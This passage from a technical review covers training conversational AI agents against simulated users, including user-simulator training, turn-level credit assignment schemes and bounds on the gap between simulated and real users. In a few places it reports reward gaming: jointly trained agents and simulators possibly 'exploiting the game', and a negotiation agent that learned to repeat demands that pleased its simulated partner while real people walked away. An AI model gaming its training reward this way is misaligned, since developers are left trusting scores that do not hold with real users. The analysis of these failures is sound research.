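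In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead asked 1,058 participants to do everyday tasks of their own choosing with an AI model and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. This produced 10,174 thoughts across 2,155 conversations. In one, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. The user's thoughts show an anxious, inexperienced traveller on the way to a conference who finds the assistant's checklist generic, but the next message only asks for a more structured breakdown. Leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation, and access to the thoughts improved predictions of what users did next by a relative 41.7%.

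### Three stages of training in MIMESIS

*MIMESIS* uses these reports in the second of three training stages. The first is role-swapped fine-tuning on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. In the second, the model learns from the ThoughtTrace conversations to write a private thought and then the message. This stage is much smaller and took 45 minutes.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on 24 kinds of task. One trains the simulator to be difficult in ways that the researchers found in ThoughtTrace. GPT-5.6 searched its conversations for uncooperative behaviour and sorted the results into 13 types. The most common, at 41% of cases, is judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned. Others include adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, ignoring a clarifying question, and blaming the assistant for not guessing a detail the user left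 out.

To practise these, the simulator plays a customer talking to a frozen support agent. The program assigns it one of the 13 behaviours, or none in a third of cases, and a judge scores the conversation:

$$r = \frac{2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c}{5.0}$$

In this formula, $e$ is how clearly the behaviour appears, $p$ is whether it comes at a suitable moment, $n$ is naturalness and $c$ is consistency with the facts of the case. The program halves the reward if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency has a small weight, even though an agent can't learn much from failing to satisfy a customer whose story is impossible. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a simulated customer who contradicts the case file but gets full marks on the other three measures still earns 0.9.

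The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator scored 65.7 on the SOUL-Index, a collection of tests of human simulation, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. HumanLM scored 49.6, no better than the untrained model it started from (49.7), so its gains did not carry over to this test. MIMESIS had an advantage because its third stage included 23 SOUL tasks. Its result on RealUserSim, which compares whole conversations with human ones, is more convincing. It scored 94.0 there, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Most of that lead came from how the simulator paced the conversation and released information. Several models already kept to a persona almost perfectly.

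Having the simulator practise difficult behaviours is probably the most useful idea here for training agents, since imitation alone produces them only as often as they appear in the logs. The researchers chose how often it practises each behaviour without using the counts from ThoughtTrace, which they don't claim represent the general population.

### Where the logs run out

A user model trained on human conversations reflects who took part in them and how researchers filtered them. When toxic conversations are removed, the model has few examples of abuse to learn from. It also has few long conversations to learn from. Jin and colleagues found that over 60% of WildChat conversations consist of one message and one reply, while half of those in ThoughtTrace had at least four of each. However, ThoughtTrace participants were disproportionately young and educated, and they were paid to work in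 ten-minute sessions. When Suh and colleagues prepared a newer version of WildChat, their rule against repeated phrases removed 768,835 of 1,016,665 English conversations. The remaining conversations are presumably closer to ordinary use, but the rule can't distinguish automated traffic from a request that many people make.

A harder problem is that the old agent affects how users behave in the logs. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time and the second 20%. The agent in the logs recommended them equally often, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. Suppose researchers label each conversation "buys" or "leaves" after reading all of it, and train a simulator to follow the label. They then test a new agent that always recommends the first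 item. Its true success rate is 80%, but if the labels are assigned at the same rates as in the logs, the simulated customers buy only 50% of the time, because the labels already reflect the old agent's poor recommendations.

Goals summarised from complete WildChat conversations carry some of the same risk, but the distortion should be much smaller because they describe what the user wanted and not how the conversation ended. If the original assistant wrote faulty code and the user spent the rest of the conversation fixing it, the summary may list fixing an error as the user's goal. A simulated user with that goal could report the error to a new agent whose code works.

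Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing only what was true before the conversation began, such as low patience, or having the simulator update the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far. The private evaluations and thoughts in the two October 2026 methods fit the second approach. Some evidence suggests that learning from people helps simulators deal with unfamiliar agents. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected conversations with a good and a bad shopping assistant and tested simulators on behaviour missing from their training data. Simulators trained on human data adapted more realistically than a prompted one, but all of them still differed noticeably from people.

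Most of these methods still depend on a real message to learn from. Plain imitation predicts it, HumanLM compares states with it, and Turing-RL shows it to the judge. But that message responds to what the assistant said in the logs, so it doesn't show how the user would have answered a new reply that an agent generates during training. The difficult-customer task in MIMESIS can go beyond the logs, but it relies on a judge to assess how a person would behave. Suh and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new conversations between people and the improved agent and retraining the user model on them. This would keep the user model up to date, but it would bring back some of the human labour that simulation was supposed to save.

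## Which turns receive the reward

When a simulated conversation ends, the training program has a transcript written by two models, along with one or more scores for it. Developers largely agree that the update should change only the probabilities of the agent's words, but they disagree much more about how to divide the credit among its turns.

### Updating only the agent's words

The probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ is a product of the agent's replies and the simulator's messages:

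$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid H_t)\; u(x_{t+1} \mid z, H_t, y_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters. Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$ fastest, which is the gradient. The simulator's factors don't contain $\theta$, so they drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid H_t)\right]$$

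$A_t$ is the advantage of turn $t$. The loss excludes tool results for the same reason, because a database or a timetable produces them. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard implementation, loss masking, which keeps tool results in the agent's context but leaves their tokens out of the loss. In the train booking, the loss covers the agent's question, its search and booking commands, and its confirmation, but not the traveller's messages or anything the timetable returned.

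The traveller's messages have to stay in the context because the agent's replies depend on them. Booking the 8:02 on 20 March, for example, is a good action only if the traveller has asked for that day. Without the mask, every successful conversation would also make the agent more likely to write the traveller's messages, so it might produce "20 March, before noon" itself instead of waiting for an answer.

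### Rewarding the simulator too

A simulator is often a language model too, so developers could train it on the same conversations. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Deal or No Deal?*, using a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. The researchers trained a model on 5,808 negotiations between people, then had one copy practise against another. When they updated both copies, the language drifted away from human language, so they kept the partner fixed. They also gave the learning copy one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates, to stop its own language from drifting.

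The risk is probably greater when the simulated user and the agent are rewarded for the same outcome. A simulator that is rewarded whenever the agent succeeds can increase its reward by being an easy user, for instance by stating its whole goal at once.

In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) trained both the agent and the simulated user, because they considered a good simulator about as hard to build as a good agent. The two models first learned from 1,612 recorded dialogues about finding a restaurant, then trained in dialogue with each other. Both models received the same reward for each turn, based on how much closer it brought the agent to the user's goal. The researchers updated one model for 100 dialogues while holding the other fixed, then switched.

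Before reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded in 35.3% of dialogues. Training only the agent raised this to 50.2% or 50.6%, depending on the algorithm, and training both the agent and the simulated user raised it to 61.1% or 64.7%. However, Liu and Lane measured success only in simulated dialogues, and joint training may have raised it by making the simulated user easier to work with as well as by improving the agent. A cross-simulator test with the original simulator would have helped to separate these two effects.

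Liu and Lane knew that the agent and the simulator might end up "exploiting the game". During testing, they had the simulator sample its actions from its learned probabilities, which kept it from always making the most convenient choice. Both models also phrased their messages with templates, so the models couldn't have invented a private language, but they could still have settled on a convenient order for giving out information.

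A simulator can learn from rewards more safely if the reward is for realism, as in the difficult-customer task in MIMESIS.

### Dividing the credit within one conversation

The simplest approach is to treat each reply as a complete episode and maximise its immediate reward, $\mathbb{E}[r(H_t, y_t)]$. Sparrow's training worked this way.

The alternatives take the rest of the conversation into account. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, adapted GRPO so that they could compare several of them with one formula. The advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ is

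$$A_{i,t} = \frac{\tilde{r}_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\tilde{r}_{i,t}$ is the credit that a scheme gives to the turn, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole-conversation scores in the group. (They also add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

Take two rollouts of the train task. In rollout 1 the agent asks for the date, books the right train, and then offers a hotel that the traveller doesn't want. Its turn-level rewards are (0, 1, 0). In rollout 2 it asks the same question but books the wrong train and never corrects the mistake, so its rewards are (0, 0, 0). The totals are 1 and 0, which makes both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ equal to 0.5. The schemes then give these advantages:

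| Scheme | Credit for turn $t$ | Question | Booking | Hotel offer | Each turn of rollout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared final reward | $\sum_{j=1}^{T} r_j$ | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Raw turn-level reward | $r_t$ | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward-to-go, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{j-t} r_j$ | +0.8 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Exponential mapping | $0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{1 - e^{-k r_t}}{1 - e^{-k}}$ | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

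$T$ is the number of agent turns, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $k$ sets the curvature of the exponential mapping.

Ordinary GRPO uses the shared reward. Qian and colleagues write it as a constant for every turn, which matches GRPO if the constant is the rollout's own score. The hotel offer then receives as much credit as the booking. This should average out over enough rollouts, since conversations without the offer will succeed just as often, but it slows learning.

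Using raw turn-level rewards is worse. The useful question gets −1, the same reward as the wrong booking in rollout 2. Five of the six turns get −1, so the update makes nearly everything the agent did less likely.

Reward-to-go corrects this by giving the question 0.9 of the reward for the booking it made possible. The hotel offer gets −1 because no reward comes after it. But a polite goodbye would get −1 for the same reason, and the identical question in rollout 2 gets −1 because the agent later made a mistake.

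The exponential mapping converts rewards between 0 and 1 to values between 0.5 and 1, so that turns without a reward are at less of a disadvantage. In this example, it treats the question and the hotel offer alike and does not penalize the failed conversation.

Lewis and colleagues used another rule, which gives words less credit the further they are from the end. If the final score is $R$ and the running average score is $\bar{R}$, a word at position $k$ in a dialogue of $K$ words receives $0.95^{K-k}(R - \bar{R})$. In a dialogue of 50 words, about the average for the human negotiations, the first word gets about 8% as much credit as the last. This suits haggling, where the closing offers decide the result, but it would suit the traveller's agent poorly, because its most useful turn comes first.

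Developers also have to choose the whole-conversation score that determines $\mu$ and $\sigma$. They can add up the turn-level rewards or discount the later ones:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} r_j, \qquad R_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{j-1} r_j$$

If one rollout books the right train in its second turn and another in its fourth, after two needless questions, the rewards in each sum to 1 and GRPO gets no training signal from the pair. Discounting makes the scores 0.9 and about 0.73, so a shared reward gives the quicker conversation an advantage of +1 and the slower one −1. A success and a failure would also get +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

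### UserRL's comparison of the schemes

Qian and colleagues tested the schemes in eight environments, including planning a trip, persuading someone, and guessing what the user is thinking of. They trained agents in five and kept three for testing. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. In reinforcement learning, the agents ran eight rollouts per task, of up to 16 turns each, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the user. GPT-4o played the user in the tests. The scores below are averages, multiplied by 100:

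| Credit for each turn | Whole-conversation score | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Sum | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| Shared | Discounted | 52.7 | 56.5 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted | 51.5 | 53.4 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted | 49.0 | 55.4 |

The untrained 4B model scored 29.3, so every scheme in the table was a large improvement. Replacing the sum with the discounted score added about 6 points for both agents. With discounted scores, the choice of turn-level credit changed the result by at most 3.7 points, and the simplest option, sharing the reward, did best. Qian and colleagues conclude that conversation-level scoring matters more than distinguishing between turns.

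This applies only to the schemes that worked. The comparison excludes raw turn-level rewards because training with them quickly collapsed, so a bad choice of turn-level credit can still make training fail. The averages also depend heavily on travel planning, which supplied 471 of the 1,010 test tasks. For the 8B agent, discounting raised the score for discovering a hidden numerical rule from 26.9 to 42.3 but lowered the score for customer-service tasks from 21.2 to 18.2.

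Discounting also made the agents quicker. On a measure that gives more weight to early rewards, the 8B agent with shared credit scored 0.65 with discounting and 0.45 without. This is expected because the measure and the training score both favour speed.

Qian and colleagues suggest that turn-level credit added so little because the exponential mapping gives a perceptive question and an irrelevant one the same credit if both earn zero, and because reward-to-go assumes that the turns closest to a reward contributed most to it. They doubt that any one formula will suit every environment.

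Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of turn-level rewards in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. In one experiment, an agent had two turns to search Wikipedia and answer a trivia question. When it was rewarded only for the final answer, it got 0% right. Adding rewards for the search raised this to 33.5% when the rewards were merged into one total, and to 50.1% when each turn received its own reward.

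The conflict with UserRL is smaller than it looks, because the two methods use different baselines. Wei and colleagues compare a turn's reward with the rewards for other actions at the same turn, starting from the same history. They combine these comparisons with one for the final outcome:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{l=t}^{T-1} \alpha^{l-t} A^{I}_{i,l} + \alpha^{T-t} A^{O}_i$$

$A^{I}$ is the advantage for an intermediate reward, $A^{O}$ is the advantage for the outcome, and $\alpha$ discounts later terms. The agent's question about the date would have an intermediate advantage of zero because the other opening turns also earned nothing. It would still get a share of the credit for the booking. A program could also check whether each search had worked. There was no simulated user, and few people's replies can be checked so clearly.

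This version of GRPO requires $G^{T-1}$ rollouts per task because the agent tries $G$ actions from the same history at every turn except the last. With five actions and five turns, that is 625 rollouts, compared with five for ordinary GRPO. Wei and colleagues also tried Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose prediction network supplies the baseline without branching. Turn-level rewards also did best with PPO.

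### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Reward-to-go from a single rollout is a noisy measure of a reply's value, since the rest of the conversation could have gone differently. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead sample possible continuations of a reply and use their average score as its reward:

$$\text{MR}(y_t \mid H_t, z) = \mathbb{E}_{F \sim P(\cdot \mid H_t, y_t)}\left[R(H_t, y_t, F \mid z)\right]$$

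MR stands for multiturn-aware reward, and $F$ is a simulated continuation of the conversation, with a prompted GPT-4o-mini as the user. $R$ scores the whole conversation as a task score, such as the accuracy of the final answer, plus an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the agent was, minus a penalty for length. To limit computation, the program simulates at most $w$ further turns.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, wrongly assuming that the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words. Another asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies received a task score of zero, since the first contained the wrong code and the second contained no code. When two or three later turns were simulated before scoring, the question scored much higher,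 because the simulated user answered it and the agent then wrote the right function.

Wu and colleagues compared these look-ahead rewards with immediate ones on document writing. The look-ahead rewards generally led to better documents and shorter conversations, even when the immediate reward included the same task, length and engagement scores. Wu and colleagues preferred $w = 2$ as a compromise between results and computation.

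The agents started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The best one solved 16.5% of the mathematics tasks, compared with 11.0% for the untrained model and 12.5% for the untrained model with a prompt to ask more questions. The best coding result was 14.0%, compared with 9.3% for the untrained model and 11.0% with the prompt. These scores are low, but the method also did well in a test with 201 people.

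Training made the agent only partly selective about when to ask for clarification. Wu and colleagues took the version they had trained on coding and tested it on a different set of questions, some ambiguous and others clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

*Regressing the Relative Future* introduces REFUEL, a method that takes less compute because it needs only two continuations. The program runs a conversation, returns to a random turn $t$, has the agent write a different reply $y'$ to the same history, and continues from there to the end. Because the two conversations are identical before turn $t$, the difference between their final scores, $R - R'$, is an unbiased estimate of how much better the original reply $y$ was than $y'$.

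To turn this into an update, the researchers begin with the policy that would maximise expected reward while staying close to the current one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid H_t) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid H_t)\, e^{\eta Q(H_t, y)}}{Z(H_t)}$$

$Q(H_t, y)$ is the expected final score after reply $y$, and $\eta$ controls the size of the change. $Z(H_t)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it, because it is a sum over every possible reply, but it is the same for $y$ and $y'$. Taking logarithms and subtracting one reply's equation from the other's makes it cancel. Training therefore minimises

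$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid H_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid H_t)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid H_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid H_t)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

In the landlord example, the question led to a score of 8 and the guess led to a 4, so the difference is 4. With $\eta = 0.1$, the loss is zero when the bracket equals 0.4. At that point, the ratio of the agent's probability of asking to its probability of guessing is about 1.5 times what it was before.

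*Regressing the Relative Future* compares its method, REFUEL, with several that train only on the last turn. All the agents started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model simulated the user, and GPT-4 compared each agent's replies with the starting model's. One last-turn method used a similar regression loss to train the agent's final reply to a recorded history. Its agent won 60.0% of comparisons at the first turn but only 48.4% at the fifth, while REFUEL's won 55.2% at the first and 58.6% at the fifth. Averaged over five turns, REFUEL won 56.6%, compared with 51.5% for that method and 54.2% for one that trained only on the last turn of simulated conversations.

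The researchers also ran a version with no simulated user, in which the questions came from recorded conversations and did not depend on the agent's replies. REFUEL still led on the same collection of reasoning tasks, with 79.6% compared with 73.4% for the best alternative. So part of its advantage comes from the agent practising with its own earlier replies, even when the user doesn't react to them.

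### Comparing turns in the same situation

REFUEL creates comparable turns by going back to the same history. Finding them among rollouts the program has already generated would take less computation, but two free-text conversations almost never have identical histories. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *MICA* with emotional-support conversations, where the simulated user's state depends on everything the agent has said and the rollouts diverge from the first turn.

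Their solution was to compare turns with the same position in the conversation. A judge estimates how far the user is from feeling fully supported, and each turn's reward $r_{i,t}$ is the reduction in that distance. The advantage mixes a comparison of the reward-to-go, $R_{i,t}$, with one of the immediate reward:

$$A_{i,t} = \alpha\, \frac{R_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

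Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are computed over turn $t$ alone across the rollouts, while $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are computed over the immediate rewards of all turns. With equal weights and a discount of 0.9, the three turns of the successful train booking would get about +0.3, +1.6 and −0.2. The hotel offer is no longer heavily penalized, because the last turn of the other rollout also earned nothing.

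On a benchmark of long supportive conversations, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 after GRPO and 84.2 with this method, averaged over three runs. Another algorithm that used the same turn-level rewards reached 78.3, so a good part of the gain over GRPO probably came from the rewards themselves. Zhang and colleagues built their training environment from the same benchmark, though with a different model as user and judge. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the gain over the untrained model was only 1.7 points.

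*Not Every User Says It All*, from October 2026, proposes a closer match called State-Grouped Policy Optimization, or STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes a private note about what the task needs, what information is missing and what its last tool calls returned. The program reduces the note to a key made up of the pending task, the kinds of detail already known and the result of the last tool call. Turns from different rollouts of a task form a group if they have the same key, provided that at least three rollouts reach it. Each grouped turn gets an adjustment on top of its conversation's ordinary GRPO advantage $A_i$:

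$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \text{clip}\left(\frac{g_{i,t} - \bar{g}}{\sigma},\ \pm 3\right), \qquad g_{i,t} = 0.95^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

$R_i$ is the final reward, $T_i$ is the number of turns in the rollout, $\bar{g}$ is the group's average $g$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final rewards for the task. "Clip" limits the adjustment to between −3 and 3.

The researchers illustrate this with a restaurant booking. Three of eight rollouts reach a point where the agent has found restaurants but doesn't know the day. In two of them the agent asks for the day and later succeeds, while in the third it books without knowing the day and fails. Four of the eight rollouts succeed overall, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the ordinary advantages are +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average for the group of three is 0.544. The booking made without the day gets a further (0 − 0.544)/0.5, or −1.09, for a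 total of −2.09. Both questions get extra credit, and the one in the conversation that finished sooner gets more.

The main test used ToolWOZ, a set of tasks such as booking hotels, restaurants and trains. The agents were trained and tested with "weak users", simulated users whose sentences the program replaced with a marker for inaudible speech about 40% of the time. With a 2-billion-parameter model, STAGPO succeeded on 76.8% of tasks and GRPO on 72.0%. STAGPO's three training runs ranged from 75.7% to 77.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, STAGPO succeeded on 81.5% and GRPO on 74.8%, from one run each.

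The smaller STAGPO agent was first briefly fine-tuned on 33 of the model's own dialogues, while the GRPO agent that scored 72.0% was not. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, GRPO reached only 62.5%, or 60.1% when the agent also wrote the notes. The comparison between turns therefore seems to have helped, since the notes alone did not improve GRPO's score. The fine-tuning apparently hurt GRPO, so 4.8 points is the fairer estimate of the practical gain.

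The researchers also trained the same fine-tuned model with UserRL's way of calculating advantages, and it reached 57.9%, below ordinary GRPO. This is one more reason not to assume that UserRL's ranking of schemes holds generally.

All the tests used simulated users, and STAGPO did not score highest in every one. When the smaller agents were trained and tested with users who sent complete messages, STAGPO scored 82.3%, above GRPO's 74.9% but below the 85.3% of another method, InfoPO. At a masking rate of 20%, it tied with GRPO at 74.8%.

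More direct attempts to reward good turns had failed earlier in the project. The researchers tried a small bonus for asking about missing information, but its signal differed from the task reward in only 6.6% of groups, and it didn't change the agent's behaviour. Rewarding accurate notes lowered success in training, since a note's accuracy was almost unrelated to whether the conversation succeeded. *Not Every User Says It All* avoids this problem because the notes only need to be consistent. If every rollout makes the same mistake in its note, the program can still compare the right turns.

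### Choosing a scheme

One-turn episodes are enough when each reply stands alone, as with many factual questions. For short tasks with a reliable final check, a shared reward is a sensible default. A discounted conversation score is worth adding if unnecessary turns annoy users, but a support agent or tutor may need long conversations, and a discount would teach it to rush.

Reward-to-go is more useful when rewards arrive throughout a long conversation and early actions clearly make later ones possible. It needs a baseline that compares similar turns, as in Zhang and colleagues, or training will penalize anything the agent does after the last reward. Raw turn-level rewards are safe only if every useful action earns a reward immediately, and questions rarely do.

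Simulating future turns makes the most sense for open-ended work such as writing a document, where a poor early assumption may not cause trouble until several turns later. REFUEL needs one extra continuation per comparison, while CollabLLM can need several per reply because it averages over them. STAGPO avoids this simulation, but its designers have to decide for each domain what counts as the same situation, which is fairly easy for hotel bookings and much harder for a conversation about grief.

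If the correct final answer is known in advance, developers can measure progress towards it directly. After each tool call, Tao and colleagues have a frozen model calculate how probable the correct answer has become. With $d_k$ as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant, the credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

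A search that halves the remaining distance earns $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one that finds nothing useful earns about zero. The credits add up to $\ln(d_0/d_T)$ after $T$ calls, so the agent can't earn more by adding useless searches. On a difficult search benchmark, the full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6. The method could probably work for a user with one factual question, but a request for a better cover letter has no single correct answer to measure against.

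### Better credit with the wrong user

All these schemes estimate how much a reply improves the rest of the conversation, and the simulator produces the user's part of that conversation. In symbols, they estimate

$$Q^{\pi,u}(H_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{j-t} r_j \,\middle|\, H_t, y_t\right]$$

The expectation is taken over replies from the simulator $u$. The expectation over real users' replies would be different, and estimating the simulated one more precisely doesn't reduce that difference.

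Suppose an agent can guess a traveller's date, which it gets right 75% of the time, or ask for it and book the right train whenever the traveller answers. If a correct booking earns a reward of 1 and the simulated user always answers, the expected reward is 1 for asking and 0.75 for guessing, ignoring any discount. But if a third of real travellers leave when asked a question, asking them earns 0.67 on average, so guessing is better. An agent trained on this simulator with perfect credit assignment would still learn to ask every time, and would learn it sooner than with noisy credit assignment.

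REFUEL's guarantee has the same limit. *Regressing the Relative Future* proves that, if the regression is accurate, the method can do about as well as any policy that its training conversations cover. The proof applies only to performance with the user that generated those conversations.

The negotiation experiment shows the effect with real people. Against its fixed simulated partner, Lewis and colleagues' agent averaged 5.4 points out of 10 before reinforcement learning and 7.1 afterwards. Against people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, counting a failed negotiation as zero. It scored slightly higher in the deals it made, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The researchers observed that their reward-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the simulated partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

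## What theory says about an imperfect user simulator

Reinforcement-learning theory gives an upper bound on the difference between an agent's results with simulated users and its results with real ones. It also helps to explain why training can widen that difference, as it did for the negotiation agent. Much of this theory comes from work on agents, such as robots, that practise in a learned model of their surroundings. In dialogue, the user simulator is the learned model.

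### Wrong turns and wrong rewards

The user acts as the environment's transition rule, written $u$ for the simulator and $u^*$ for real users. A simulator can mislead the agent by steering the conversation somewhere a person would not, for instance by answering a question that most people would ignore. It can also do so through the reward if developers use its approval as the score, because a simulated customer's "that's perfect" then counts as success even when the agent's document is wrong.

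An outside judge that is given the hidden goal solves the problem with approval, though it may make its own mistakes. It can't correct the steering, because it only scores the conversations the simulator has produced. In the earlier example, a third of real travellers leave when asked a question but no simulated traveller does, so even a perfect judge would give full marks to every simulated conversation in which the agent asks a question.

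The usual way to compare two rules is to add up the differences between their probabilities:

$$\|u^* - u\|_1 = \sum_x |u^*(x) - u(x)|$$

This distance runs from 0 for identical rules to 2 for rules with no outcomes in common. If people accept a certain edit 70% of the time and the simulator accepts it 75% of the time, the distance is 0.05 for accepting plus 0.05 for rejecting, or 0.1. A simulator that always accepts gives the most common reaction every time, but its distance is 0.6. Suh and colleagues think prompted simulators have this fault, because their predictable messages make the transition rule nearly deterministic.

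### The bound for recorded histories

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues prove one bound for single-turn training on recorded conversations and another for training with a simulator. The bound for recorded conversations compares the trained policy $\pi$ with $\pi'$, the policy of the assistant in the records, when both talk to real users. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the average distance between the two policies' replies at turn $t$, given the same recorded history, and $\Delta_t$ the distance between the histories the policies produce by that turn.

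Both conversations start with the same kinds of opening message, so $\Delta_1 = 0$. After the agent replies, the distance between the two sets of histories and replies is at most $\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$. To see why, write $p$ for the probabilities under one policy and $q$ for those under the other, then add and subtract the same term:

$$p(H)p(y|H) - q(H)q(y|H) = [p(H) - q(H)]\,p(y|H) + q(H)\,[p(y|H) - q(y|H)]$$

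Summed over all histories and replies, the first part on the right contributes at most $\Delta_t$ and the second at most $\varepsilon_t$. The same real users then respond in both cases. Applying one rule to two distributions can't push them further apart, so

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the expected rewards at turn $t$ differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$. Adding up all $T$ turns gives

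$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le R_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1)\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. A change in the first reply can affect every turn, while a change in the last reply affects only one. If the replies differ equally at every turn, the bound therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length.

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors in single-turn training compound quadratically. But the inequality bounds improvements as well as losses, and an agent can improve on the recorded assistant only by writing different replies. $\Delta_t$ alone, which measures the covariate shift described earlier, is more worrying. How much that shift matters depends on how well the agent handles unfamiliar histories, which the proof doesn't address.

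### The bound for simulator error

The second bound keeps the policy fixed and changes the user. Let $\delta_t$ be the average distance between the simulator's reaction and a real user's at turn $t$, measured in this policy's conversations with real users. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the real and simulated histories.

After one more exchange, two things can separate the histories. The simulator may react differently from people in the same situation, which adds at most $\delta_t$. The histories may also have differed already, which carries over at most $D_t$. Therefore

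$$D_{t+1} \le D_t + \delta_t, \qquad D_1 = 0$$

The reward for a turn may depend on how the user reacts to it, so the expected rewards differ by at most $R_{\max}(D_t + \delta_t)$. The sum is

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1)\,\delta_t$$

With a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1 per turn, the limit for five turns is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), or 1.5. For ten turns it is 5.5, so doubling the length of the conversation more than triples the possible error.

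These figures are higher than they need to be for many tasks. The simulation lemma, an older result of the same kind, assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1 and depend only on the history and the reply. With the same error of 0.1, its version for a fixed number of turns gives $0.1 \times T(T-1)/4$, which is 0.5 for five turns and 2.25 for ten. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reduce this further by tracking how much the real and simulated histories still overlap. A distance of 0.1 leaves at least 95% of the overlap intact at each turn, so after $t$ turns at least $0.95^t$ remains. The older proof adds the full error every turn, even for conversations that have already diverged. The improved bound, with $\delta$ as the error per turn, is

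$$T - \frac{2}{\delta}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)^T\right)$$

This gives 0.48 for five turns and 1.97 for ten. At 50 turns, the older formula allows an error of about 61, which is more than the highest possible total of 50, while the improved one allows 31.5. But Lobel and Parr require the simulator's error to be at most 0.1 in every situation, while Wang and colleagues require this only on average.

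Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound would hold under their conditions. In dialogue terms, their example is a simulated user who has a 5% chance of leaving for good after each reply, whereas real users never leave. If each turn before the user leaves earns 1 point, five turns earn 5 points with real users and about 4.52 with the simulator, a difference equal to the bound.

### One reward at the end

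The squared growth comes from adding up a reward for every turn. Many agents receive only one reward, for the finished task, and this is how Wang and colleagues train their own. The final reward depends only on the complete conversation, so the bound becomes

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

With the same numbers, the limit is 0.5 for five turns and 1.0 for ten, so it grows linearly with the number of turns.

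When the only reward comes at the end, the limit grows linearly with the number of turns, but it is larger as a share of the highest possible score, which is 1 instead of 5 or 10. The limit is 50% of that score for five turns and 100% for ten, compared with 30% and 55% when every turn earns a reward. This is because a total over all turns includes the early ones, when the simulated conversation has had little time to go wrong, while a final reward depends entirely on where the conversation ends up. If the final reward runs from 0 to 1 and the error is never above 0.1, Lobel and Parr's overlap argument lowers the limits to about 23% and 40%.

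### What the bounds leave open

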